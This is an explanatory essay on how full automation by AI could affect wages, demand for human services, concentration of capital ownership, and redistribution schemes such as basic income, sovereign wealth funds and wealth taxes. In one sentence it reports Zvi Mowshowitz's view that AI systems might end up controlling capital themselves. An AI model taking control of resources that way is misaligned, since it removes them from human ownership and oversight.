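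*What will remain for people to do* lists such preferences as one reason paid work could survive, along with comparative advantage and decisions that call for human moral judgment. Trammell told Patel that jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as being a judge, probably won't last, because societies that let AI do them could become more efficient and outcompete the others.

The strongest case for human work therefore rests on what customers want. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where buyers value a human's involvement, which includes much more than art and live music. In an example he gave Patel, AI does almost all of a doctor's work, but the doctor still delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient. If patients will pay extra for that, the job belongs to the relational sector.

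Imas expects spending to move towards these services as people get richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, because food became cheap and people can eat only so much. Machines could do the same to most other goods. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, which attributes over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. If this pattern continues, people would buy more human services because they were richer, even if those services became no harder to automate than anything else.

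Rich households already spend this way. In a 2022 survey of American consumers, the top fifth by income spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

Imas thinks people will not tire of such goods quickly, because part of the appeal is having something that others want and can't get. He and Kristof Madarasz tested this by asking people how much they would pay for a product. Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group would be excluded from getting it. They were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, it gave them no information about the product's quality.

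The art-print experiment described earlier, which Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, tested whether AI-made goods also gain value from being scarce. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. The AI prints therefore gained about half as much, although Imas had told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to them. People seem to assume that anyone can reproduce AI work, even when the seller promises a single copy.

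These results support only part of the argument. The first experiment is about exclusivity, which a machine-made product can have too. The second suggests that human work has an advantage, but sellers might reduce that advantage by proving that an AI-made object is unique. Neither experiment can show how much people would pay for human care or teaching if machines did both extremely well.

### Whether new goods will keep drawing the money away

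Trammell agrees that even a mild taste for human work could keep wages high, provided that people get enough of everything else. He describes a person whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten points of satisfaction and human services only one. Suppose L stays at 1. When K is also 1, people spend about 9% of their money on human services. When K reaches 5 they spend 52%, and when K reaches 10 they spend 99%, because yet more machine-made goods are worth almost nothing to them. In general, the share spent on machine-made goods falls if doubling their quantity cuts the value of one more unit by over half.

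But Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because people will keep inventing new goods. The Mongolian economist would have gone wrong by leaving out cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace. In the formula, such inventions raise the ten-point limit on what machine-made goods can provide. AI could speed up invention as well as make existing goods cheaper.

Coca-Cola is a more recent example. Only one company can make it, and many people are attached to it. Yet the original drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, as other companies invented new drinks. Trammell suspects being human will give workers similarly weak protection once it is their only advantage.

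This also weakens Imas's evidence about rich households, which shows what people do with more money when the choice of goods stays the same. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell points out that ever since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, but performers still get close to 0% of total spending. Similarly, Joachim Hubmer's study of American households found that richer households spend relatively more on goods that take a lot of labour, but labour's overall share of income fell because new technology kept making capital more useful.

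Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. Care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. That figure doesn't show how many of them would still be paid after full automation, because customers currently need those workers to get the job done. Nobody knows how much of the price customers pay is for human contact.

Human services also use up the customer's time. If machine-made entertainment becomes extraordinary, an evening at an ordinary play means missing something much better, so people might turn down even a free ticket. Trammell makes the same point about taxis, arguing that someone who prefers a driverless car won't choose a human driver just because the ride is free.

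The two economists disagree less than this suggests. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell expects it to approach zero eventually, but accepts that people's preference for human work will slow the fall. He adds that a few star entertainers could keep total pay for human work high while typical workers earned very little. Care and teaching would spread the money more widely, because each nurse or teacher can serve only a limited number of people.

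### The measurement that would decide it

The history of computing supports Imas in one respect. Patel noted that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillion-fold, yet the economist Chad Jones found that computing takes a falling share of spending. People ran out of valuable uses for transistors so quickly that the value of each one fell faster than their number grew. Machine output could therefore grow enormously and still shrink as a share of the economy.

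Lately, the opposite seems to be happening. Patel said in the same interview that an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips were available, because smarter AI had made computing more useful. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. This fits Trammell's view, but a few years of shortage can't show whether valuable new uses will keep appearing for decades.

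If doubling the quantity of machine-made goods cuts their price by more than half relative to an hour of human service, spending shifts towards people. If the price falls by less than half, spending shifts towards machines and labour's share keeps shrinking. Economists would have to include newly invented goods in the quantity of machine-made goods, because Imas and Trammell disagree mainly about those goods.

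Imas suggested to Patel that researchers could collect the missing data by asking people what they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and for the same service with one task left to a person. Researchers could repeat the question every few years to see whether the extra payment grows as people get richer or shrinks as the machines improve. They can't ask about goods that don't exist yet, so they would also need to track what households buy once the first products made without human work anywhere in their supply chain go on sale.

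## How ownership concentrates when machines do the work

If wages shrink to a small part of the world's income, most people will depend on what they own or on what others give them. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) argues that ownership would then become increasingly concentrated.

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily. He argued that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, so their fortunes keep growing until a shock, such as a large war or a spendthrift heir, breaks them up. Trammell and Patel, who start from this argument, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

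Inequality has both fallen and risen in the past. At a Princeton webinar in 2024, the economist Markus Brunnermeier showed a chart by Guido Alfani in which the richest tenth's share of European wealth fell after the Black Death, then rose for a long time. Piketty's more recent book documents how the world has become relatively more equal since the late eighteenth century, according to Chicago Booth's *Thomas Piketty on Creating a More Equal Society*. Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on what has limited large fortunes and whether it would still do so under full automation.

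### Why accumulation used to limit itself

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, each earning its owner $10 a year, and one investor owns ten of them. The investor adds ten new ones. There are no extra workers to run them, so the income from each machine falls to $8.80. The investor now earns $176 instead of $100, but the other owners earn $792 instead of $900, so owners as a group earn less. Workers gain, because each has more machinery to work with and employers compete to hire them.

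Economists call capital and labour gross complements when accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income in this way, and gross substitutes when it raises that share. If the new machines could run themselves, for example, the income from each might fall only to $9.90. Owners together would earn $1,089, and their income could keep growing faster than wages.

Piketty believed that capital and labour had been substitutes for centuries, but Trammell and Patel give several reasons to doubt it. Capital's share of income has long been stable, which would be a strange coincidence if machines did not need workers. It makes more sense if they do, just as people spend similar amounts on left and right shoes because they need both. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies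 found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

The direction of invention is another clue. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same work, making the robots 1% better would add ten times as much output as making the workers 1% better. But inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarcer of the two.

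Piketty's evidence for the opposite view comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was unusually scarce, yet its share of income dipped instead of rising. Heavy regulation of capital may explain this. The economist Matthew Rognlie argues that the amount of capital and its share of income did move in opposite directions, once the figures exclude housing and account properly for depreciation and changing prices.

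AI does not seem to have ended this relationship yet. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimate that AI complements skilled workers and their equipment but still plays only a small part in production. Full automation would be different, because robots could build, run and repair other robots.

### Who owns what at the start

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

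But people own different kinds of capital. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce robots or computers. Company shares are likely to gain much more from automation. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%, which gives a Gini coefficient above 0.9. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. The Gini coefficient for income could therefore settle at, say, 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

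The starting point also depends on which companies profit from AI. In the interview with Patel, Imas said AI could turn out like electricity or like social media. Most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and firms that used it, so electricity companies never became especially powerful, whereas social media platforms kept the profits. If AI turns out like electricity, anyone with an index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company, will share in the gains.

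### How the gap would widen

Take two families that live entirely on investments, one with 100 times the wealth of the other. The richer family earns 12% a year and reinvests 90% of that, so its wealth grows by 10.8% a year. The poorer family earns 10%, reinvests half and grows by 5%. After 50 years the ratio between them is

100 × (1.108 / 1.05)^50 ≈ 1,470

to 1. The table separates the two causes.

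| Saving | Returns | Ratio after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Both reinvest 90% | Both earn 10% | 100 to 1 |
| Both reinvest 90% | 12% and 10% | 227 to 1 |
| 90% and 50% | Both earn 10% | 648 to 1 |
| 90% and 50% | 12% and 10% | 1,470 to 1 |

In this example, saving matters more than returns. The poorer family also ends up with over eleven times its original wealth.

Economists have long found that the rich save more, though they disagree about why. After full automation the reason would hardly matter, because anyone who kept saving more than others would eventually be among the richest. Trammell told Patel that such a saver could be someone who always has a use for more machines, for example to explore the universe. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend the money, but prefers to let the company build more data centres.

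Imas thinks few people want wealth purely for its own sake. Industrial magnates have usually wanted admiration too, and built libraries to get it. Patel replied that a couple of exceptions would be enough to concentrate ownership, since their wealth would outgrow everyone else's. Trammell added that such people already exist but have not taken over the economy, because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

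The rich earn higher returns partly because of economies of scale. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010, American universities that started with larger endowments tended to earn higher returns. A large fund can afford better managers and make investments that are closed to small savers.

Many of those investments are in private companies. A successful company often grows fastest before it lists on a stock exchange, so its founders, early employees and private investors receive most of the gains. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They think one reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge. Large investors can pay experts to investigate, and the company can show those investors its secrets without making them public. Extreme inequality would reinforce this trend,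 because companies would have little reason to list if small savers had little money to invest.

Trammell was less worried about this by June 2026. He told Patel that, excluding tiny companies, private firms still accounted for well under 20% of the market value of American companies, and that AI could make it easier for firms to go public. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list before long. Anthropic listed in November, so small savers can now buy its shares, although they missed the growth before the listing.

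New founders have helped limit the power of old money, because someone who starts with little can build a company worth more than an inherited fortune. If AI systems eventually start and run companies, existing investors will own those systems, and the largest new fortunes will go to people who were already rich.

### Inheritance and long-lived trusts

Most people today save from their wages. When they are old, their capital makes younger workers more productive and raises those workers' pay, so the young can save in turn. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this cycle. A child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. Skills and knowledge learned at home would no longer help the child earn a living. Unless parents handed over money early, people might also spend most of their lives with very little and become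 rich only near the end.

A family that spent its fortune would have no wages to rebuild it from. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to make more use of trusts that pay descendants an income but stop them from spending the capital quickly. Such trusts are somewhat easier to set up than they used to be. AI might make them more effective, because an AI trustee may be easier to bind to a fixed policy than a human one.

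Past fortunes shrank because of bad investments as well as extravagance. Patel suggested that if the Rockefellers' fortune had grown as fast as the economy, their heirs would be trillionaires. But before index funds, it was very hard to invest in the whole economy, and a few companies produced most of the growth. Index funds help small savers, but they also make it easier for dynasties to last.

### Risk and the Kelly rule

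Two families with the same savings and opportunities can end up with very different wealth if they take different amounts of risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to stake on an investment to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which under simple conditions gives the fastest long-run growth.

Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that wins 60% of the time and pays even money. Staking everything gives the highest average result, but a single loss means ruin, and the chance of surviving ten bets is only 0.6%. For an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 20% of the investor's wealth. Each bet then multiplies wealth by a typical factor of

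1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02

After 500 bets, an investor who follows the rule will typically have about 24,000 times their starting money. An investor who stakes only 5% of their money each time will typically have about 80 times their starting money, and one who stakes half each time will typically have lost almost everything, even though the odds favored the investor in every bet.

Trammell and Patel use a mathematical result that assumes everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities. If some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule, their share of the world's wealth will almost certainly approach 100% in the very long run. The rule isn't best for everyone, though, because someone who would suffer badly from a loss may sensibly take less risk.

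### Who would end up with most of it

Trammell and Patel conclude that, without a policy to prevent it, most of the world's wealth would go to the people who

- are richest when full automation begins;
- are most patient, or save a lot for some other reason;
- take risks in roughly the way the Kelly rule recommends;
- are most willing and able to bind themselves and their heirs to continue.

They advise anyone else who wants a large share to buy into private AI companies early and take unusually large risks. Most people who tried this would go bust, but cautious investors would fall too far behind to catch up.

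People who expected this would want to start saving before full automation arrived. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI labour to go to people in proportion to their wealth. In the main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% if households do not compete for AI labour by building up wealth. Such high rates would be easy to notice long before machines could do every job, so interest rates offer a way to check what savers believe.

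Having many children would not help a family keep its share of the world's wealth, because each child would inherit less. But if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the typical one, groups with the highest birth rates could come to own most of the world. This could happen more easily than it could today, when parents with many children have less to spend on each one's education, which lowers the children's future wages. Once wages no longer mattered, large families would not have that disadvantage.

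### Obsolete machines and the limits of accumulation

All this assumes that capital keeps earning a good return however much of it people build. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income to 70 or 80% but doubts that it will approach 100%. Unless machines could replace workers perfectly in every job, capital would have to grow without limit. People keep adding to it only as long as

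return on a new machine > depreciation + impatience

Impatience is the yearly return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5%. Depreciation includes wear, but AI hardware loses more value to obsolescence. A chip may lose 30% of its value in a year because a better one has come out. To cover both impatience and depreciation, a new machine would have to earn about 33% a year, no matter how many machines already existed. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push the return below that.

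The argument about shortages is strong, but obsolescence may be less of an obstacle. The progress that makes old chips worthless also makes computing cheaper, so each dollar saved buys more computing. As Trammell explained to Patel, the number of machines can grow very quickly while the price of each one collapses.

Albrecht's limit applies to total capital, so ownership could become more concentrated even if the total stopped growing. The model assumes that all savers are equally patient. If some people were content with a 3% return and others wanted 5%, the patient ones would keep buying machines after the others had stopped, and would gradually come to own most of them.

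Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it has already done so. This is a fair criticism of the distant forecast, but Albrecht is more convincing about the decades before full automation, when workers would still be needed and a tax on capital could lower their wages.

### If everyone had the same AI adviser

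In *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, Rudolf Laine expects wealth inequality to stay fixed because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers and will therefore earn the same return. Everyone, rich or poor, would keep the relative position they held when AI took over.

Trammell and Patel agree that brilliant human investors will lose their advantage. But they expect people to get equally good advice only if they can spend the same amount on it. Advising a fund of $1 billion doesn't have to cost a thousand times as much as advising one of $1 million, so the larger fund can afford more analysis for every dollar it invests. Returns could also differ if private companies stay closed to small savers.

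Even with identical returns, the distribution would stay fixed only if everyone saved the same share of their income. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander's reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, gives an example, although Alexander also says that inequality would stop growing. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year, and investments briefly grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saves half of one year's payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. If people also stop dying of old age, anyone who began investing centuries earlier will be far richer than people born later, even if the first investment was small.

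Alexander also considers whether large families would break up fortunes. If a tycoon's wealth grows by 10.8% a year, like the richer family's, it becomes about 22 times larger in 30 years. Split equally among four children, it would give each of them more than five times what the tycoon had at the start. Cheap childcare by robots might allow some rich people to have hundreds of children, which would divide their fortunes much further, but the fortunes of those who chose not to would stay intact.

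### Why the gap might or might not matter

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks whether ownership of the robots would matter if the robots already met everyone's material desires. He also finds it odd to imagine that AI this capable would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz shares this second doubt. He calls Trammell and Patel's conclusion "basic math" given their assumptions, but thinks AI systems would more probably end up controlling the capital themselves, a possibility that a later section considers.

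Mowshowitz sees no obvious harm in one human having a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and freedom from ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that the world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so people who colonised it might never meet anyone much richer than themselves.

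The gap between the two families looks smaller when measured by spending. The richer family spends 1.2% of its wealth each year, while the poorer one spends 5%. At the start, the richer family owns 100 times as much as the poorer one but spends 24 times as much. After 50 years it owns 1,470 times as much and spends about 350 times as much. The money that rich people don't spend on themselves still lets them decide what the machines build, and they can use it to influence elections or buy newspapers. Mowshowitz considers this the best reason to worry about the gap in wealth, although some economists think only the gap in spending matters for welfare.

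### What giving the money away would change

Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that the rich will not become far more generous than they have been. Some of the people who stand to gain most from AI have promised to be. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune (October 2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*

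If the richer family gave away 80% of its wealth at the start, its lead would fall from 100 to 1 to 20 to 1. But if it then saved and invested as before, the lead would return to 100 to 1 in about 30 years. To reduce the gap permanently, the family would have to keep giving or reinvest less.

The effect also depends on who receives the donation. Giving shares directly to poor people makes ownership more equal, but shares given to a foundation still belong to one large investor. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 12% could spend that much and still grow by about 7%, faster than the poorer family. Trammell and Patel therefore expect foundations and charitable trusts that spend slowly to own a growing share of the world.

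Some donors would have a principled reason to wait. Trammell told Patel that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total happiness, might keep accumulating wealth to create vast numbers of happy beings later. Patel suggested that very rich people have given money away partly because they were going to die and did not want their children to have it. If people lived much longer, they could put off giving for centuries.

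Philanthropy could do more to prevent poverty than to reduce inequality. Mowshowitz points out that supporting everyone would cost little compared with the total wealth of such a world, so private donors might be able to pay for it. But people with nothing else to live on would then depend on the donors' goodwill. And if donors gave away most of their fortunes, the people who gave nothing would own a larger share of private wealth.

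Companies can promise to share their profits before anyone becomes rich, but they may change the terms later. OpenAI originally capped some investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any further profit would go to its non-profit parent. In December 2024, it announced plans to replace this arrangement with a for-profit company with a charity attached. Astral Codex Ten argues that the original structure would have left far more for the public if the company came to earn a large share of the world's income.

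Founders can also give away their shares without giving up control. At Anthropic, a separate trust elects most of the board, but Fortune reports that one share, which the founders hold through their company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they donate the equity they have pledged.

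## Sharing the gains within and between countries

People who depended on gifts from the owners of the machines would be in a weak position, so most plans for sharing the gains rely on governments. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges these plans by how much control citizens would get over the capital itself, leaving aside how governments would raise the money. It compares the choice to the older argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps.

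| Proposal | What a citizen receives | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Whatever the owners choose to give | Any donor, at any time |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Whoever controls the government's budget |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or public services, paid for by shares the state owns | The government or the fund's managers |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in the citizen's own name | A government willing to seize private property, or a citizen who sells |
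| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that the citizen can physically shut down | Anyone able to disable the switches |

The proposals lower in the table would make it harder to cut people off, but they would also be harder to set up.

### From gifts to kill switches

Trammell and Ho explain how philanthropy could last, though nobody seriously proposes to rely on it. Robot owners need one another's cooperation, and they might cooperate only with owners who give money to the rest of the population every year. A falling-out among the owners could end the giving, and the people living on it could do nothing to stop that.

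Basic income has the most famous supporters. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), Musk calls his version "universal high income" and thinks robots will produce so much that government cheques won't cause inflation. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas worried that people living on a government cheque would depend on whoever was in power, whereas today they can sell their labour whoever wins the election. Trammell and Ho think this may be too gloomy, because rich countries already support old, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. That is only partly reassuring, since the workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves and so have their own reason to support them.

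A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and withdraws the money gradually as earnings rise, has the same weakness but works faster. It could guarantee a minimum income from the day it became law, while a gift of shares would do little for someone who lost a job six months later. Imas therefore expects countries to need several schemes at once.

A state with a sovereign wealth fund owns shares and uses the income for its citizens. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, and Norway's helps pay for public services. The state can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company it has shares in moves abroad.

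Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American plan in June 2026. A one-time tax would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies and put it in a $7 trillion fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. If the fund paid out 5% a year, it would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Paying everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate would require about $140 trillion, so people could live on the payments only if the companies became about twenty times as valuable.

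A fund that owns half the shares loses money when they fall, and its payments would then have to shrink, although Sanders's office says the companies, and not the government, would bear any losses. The fund's seven commissioners would also have sweeping influence over the AI sector and the broader economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*. The transfer could face constitutional challenges, according to a report for Congress cited in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

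AI companies have suggested much smaller stakes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the payment would be about $100 a year. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want such a deal as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that earned money from an AI company would have a reason to regulate it less strictly.

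Politicians elsewhere on the spectrum have also taken up the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump has talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public". James Talarico campaigned for a Texas Senate seat on an "AI dividend" that he compared to a royalty cheque, according to Knight's *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). These are still proposals. The existing funds in Alaska and Norway grew out of revenue from oil fields, which can't be moved abroad.

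Universal basic capital would give the shares to citizens directly. A government that wanted to take them back would have to attack private property, which would also alarm richer shareholders. Patel asked what would happen if the government gave everyone shares in Anthropic, and then Anthropic became worthless and an obscure robotics company took over its business. Imas agreed that choosing the wrong shares is the scheme's main risk. Trammell told Patel that the government could buy the shares with money from a broad tax, and hoped that it would not seize part of a company just because the company is well known.

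The government could also hand out cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widely spread ownership protects people who own nothing, because it limits what the richest can do with their machines. And a state can manage investments for millions of people more cheaply than they could separately. The last reason favours a single national fund over individual accounts, especially if only large investors can buy into private companies.

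In the extreme case, each citizen would own some equipment and have a kill switch that could shut it down or destroy it, much as workers can withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit the risks would be immense if a country did this badly, since an attacker who gained control of the switches could, for example, threaten the power supply. They include the idea mainly to show that governments could give people far more control than shareholders have.

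### What governments could tax

A tax on spending does the least harm to growth. Suppose someone with $100 can spend it now or invest it until it doubles. If the government takes 20% of all spending, they can buy $80 worth of goods now or $160 worth later, so waiting still doubles what they get. If it instead takes 20% of investment income, they can spend $100 now or $180 later, which makes waiting less attractive.

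But a flat tax on spending would not stop fortunes from growing. The richer of the two families in the previous section spends only 1.2% of its wealth each year, so the 20% tax would cost it 0.24% of its wealth a year. The poorer family, which spends 5%, would pay 1%. A government could charge big spenders a higher rate, but they might delay their spending until a later government lowered it.

Trammell therefore agrees with Piketty that governments should tax wealth, at rates that rise with the size of the fortune. The tax would have to take about 5.2% of the richer family's wealth every year to stop its lead from growing, assuming neither family changed its behaviour. This would slow the economy more than a similar tax does today. Long-run growth in rich countries now comes mainly from technology that saves labour, so a lower saving rate doesn't permanently reduce it. In a fully automated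 economy, growth would come from machines building more machines, so less saving would permanently slow growth.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less worried that taxes would slow growth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects powerful AI to make growth so fast and robust that sharing it becomes the harder problem, and he suggests funding a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Both arguments could be right, since a tax could slow growth a great deal and still leave it faster than any country has known. Patel also raised the concern that a wealth tax might start at 0.5% and gradually rise, as income tax did. Investors who expected that would invest less from the start.

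Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than taxes on money people plan to spend themselves. People seem to care less about the money they leave, and about half of it is left over because they die sooner than planned. Trammell suggests taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment for every newborn. But the tax would raise little if medicine kept the richest people alive for centuries.

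Taxes on land and minerals avoid both of the usual drawbacks, because owners can't respond by making less land or moving it abroad. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and that is roughly the most these taxes could raise, because nobody would want to own land that was taxed more than it earned. While the resource share stayed low, these taxes could do little to reduce inequality, but they could still do a lot to reduce poverty. If the world economy became fifty times larger, 5% of its income would be two and a half times the world's entire income today.

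Governments could also require the rich to spend a minimum share of their assets, as American foundations already must. This would stop the wealth of the keenest savers from outgrowing everyone else's. Confiscating whatever people failed to spend would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. The rich might get around the rule by "spending" on things that resemble investment, such as research. Trammell thinks poor people might need the opposite rule, a maximum rate of spending, so that they don't use up the assets their families will always need.

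### Why fast growth makes capital harder to tax

Most people care much more about where they live than about where their investments are. Governments therefore find capital harder to tax than wages, and full automation would make this a bigger problem.

Suppose an investor has $1 million of capital in each of two countries. One country introduces a capital tax, and the investor leaves the existing capital there but puts all new investment, including the income from both countries, into the other. Ignoring the tax payments themselves, at a yearly return of r the untaxed country will have

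2(1 + r)^t − 1

million dollars of the investor's capital after t years. At a return of 5%, it has twice as much as the taxed country after about 8 years. At 100%, this takes about seven months.

The calculation assumes that capital doesn't wear out. But AI chips may lose 30% of their value in a year, and the investor can also move the money for replacing them to the untaxed country. If the investor does this and earns 5% after replacement costs, the taxed country has $0.7 million left after one year and the untaxed country has $1.4 million, already twice as much.

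Companies today also stay because they need skilled workers. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, including empty regions, and perhaps international waters or outer space, where no government has the right to tax them.

Countries can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. In 2010, the United States passed a law imposing a 30% tax on payments from America to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its traditional banking secrecy. This worked partly because the Swiss economy is small. Trammell points out that a future haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest of the world combined, and punishing it would then do other countries too much harm. Countries would have to reach an international agreement before that happened. AI might help governments monitor and enforce it, but Trammell calls this a tenuous hope.

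Capital flight strengthens the case for acquiring shares early, because a citizen or national fund that owns part of a company receives dividends wherever the company moves. It is also a reason to tax spending, since people can escape those taxes only by moving away themselves.

### Whether voters would choose to share

History gives little reason to expect societies to reduce inequality deliberately. In *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel concluded that every large reduction in inequality followed total war, violent revolution, the collapse of a state or a pandemic. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and power, cites this finding and expects the same pattern to hold when AI arrives, because countries racing to build AI would be trying to attract investors and the largest AI companies might be as powerful as states. The essays allow for one exception, a new political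 movement of people who have lost their jobs and can spend all their time on politics.

Trammell thinks redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies. Once machines do the work, high taxes can't discourage it. People also tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than high pay.

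Past falls in inequality may not be a good guide, because some of them happened through the labour market. The Black Death reduced inequality largely by making workers scarce, which raised their wages. After full automation, a plague would no longer have that effect. Automation would therefore remove one way that inequality used to fall, but it wouldn't make voters any more willing to reduce inequality deliberately.

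In November 2026, Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including their stakes in companies. Opponents said it would drive the wealthy out of the state (Kaplow, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, 2026). Billionaires spent $378 million on the campaign against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). Voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to introduce (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026).

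The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). They were willing to tax the rich but preferred to tax income rather than assets, the opposite of what Trammell's point about deserved wealth would suggest. One state's vote can't settle the question, since billionaires can leave California more easily than they can leave the United States, and most voters still live on wages. The rejected asset tax would also have had little lasting effect on inequality, because a fortune growing by 10.8% a year, like the richer family's, would recover from a single 5% tax in about six months.

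Scheidel's finding is about large falls in inequality, but a society could prevent poverty without such a fall. Voters in many countries have created pensions and public health care while leaving the largest fortunes intact. If the economy grew enormously, a similar compromise could give everyone a comfortable life while the gap in wealth kept widening.

### Why poor countries would stop catching up

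Governments would find it even harder to share the gains with people in other countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries have to develop new technology to grow, while poor countries can import existing machines and methods. A tailor in a poor country who sews two shirts a day by hand might make twenty with an imported machine. Because the tailor's wages are low, a manufacturer can earn more by sending the machine there than by adding another one in a rich country.

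If robots sew shirts, a factory can produce the same number anywhere, so low wages are no longer a reason to build it in a poor country. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Trammell expects this to end catch-up growth. Each country's income per person would then depend roughly on how much capital per person it started with. If one country started with a twentieth as much capital per person as another, and both saved and invested equally well, its people would keep earning about a twentieth as much.

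Some countries could still gain ground because they have resources that machines need. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states, where energy is plentiful. But even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, those resources would bring them only about 5% of the world's income, probably for a long time. In practice they own less, because foreigners hold many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

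Countries that make essential parts of AI hardware, such as Taiwan and South Korea, should do well during the transition, though machines could eventually build similar factories elsewhere. Countries that already own a large share of foreign companies have a more durable advantage.

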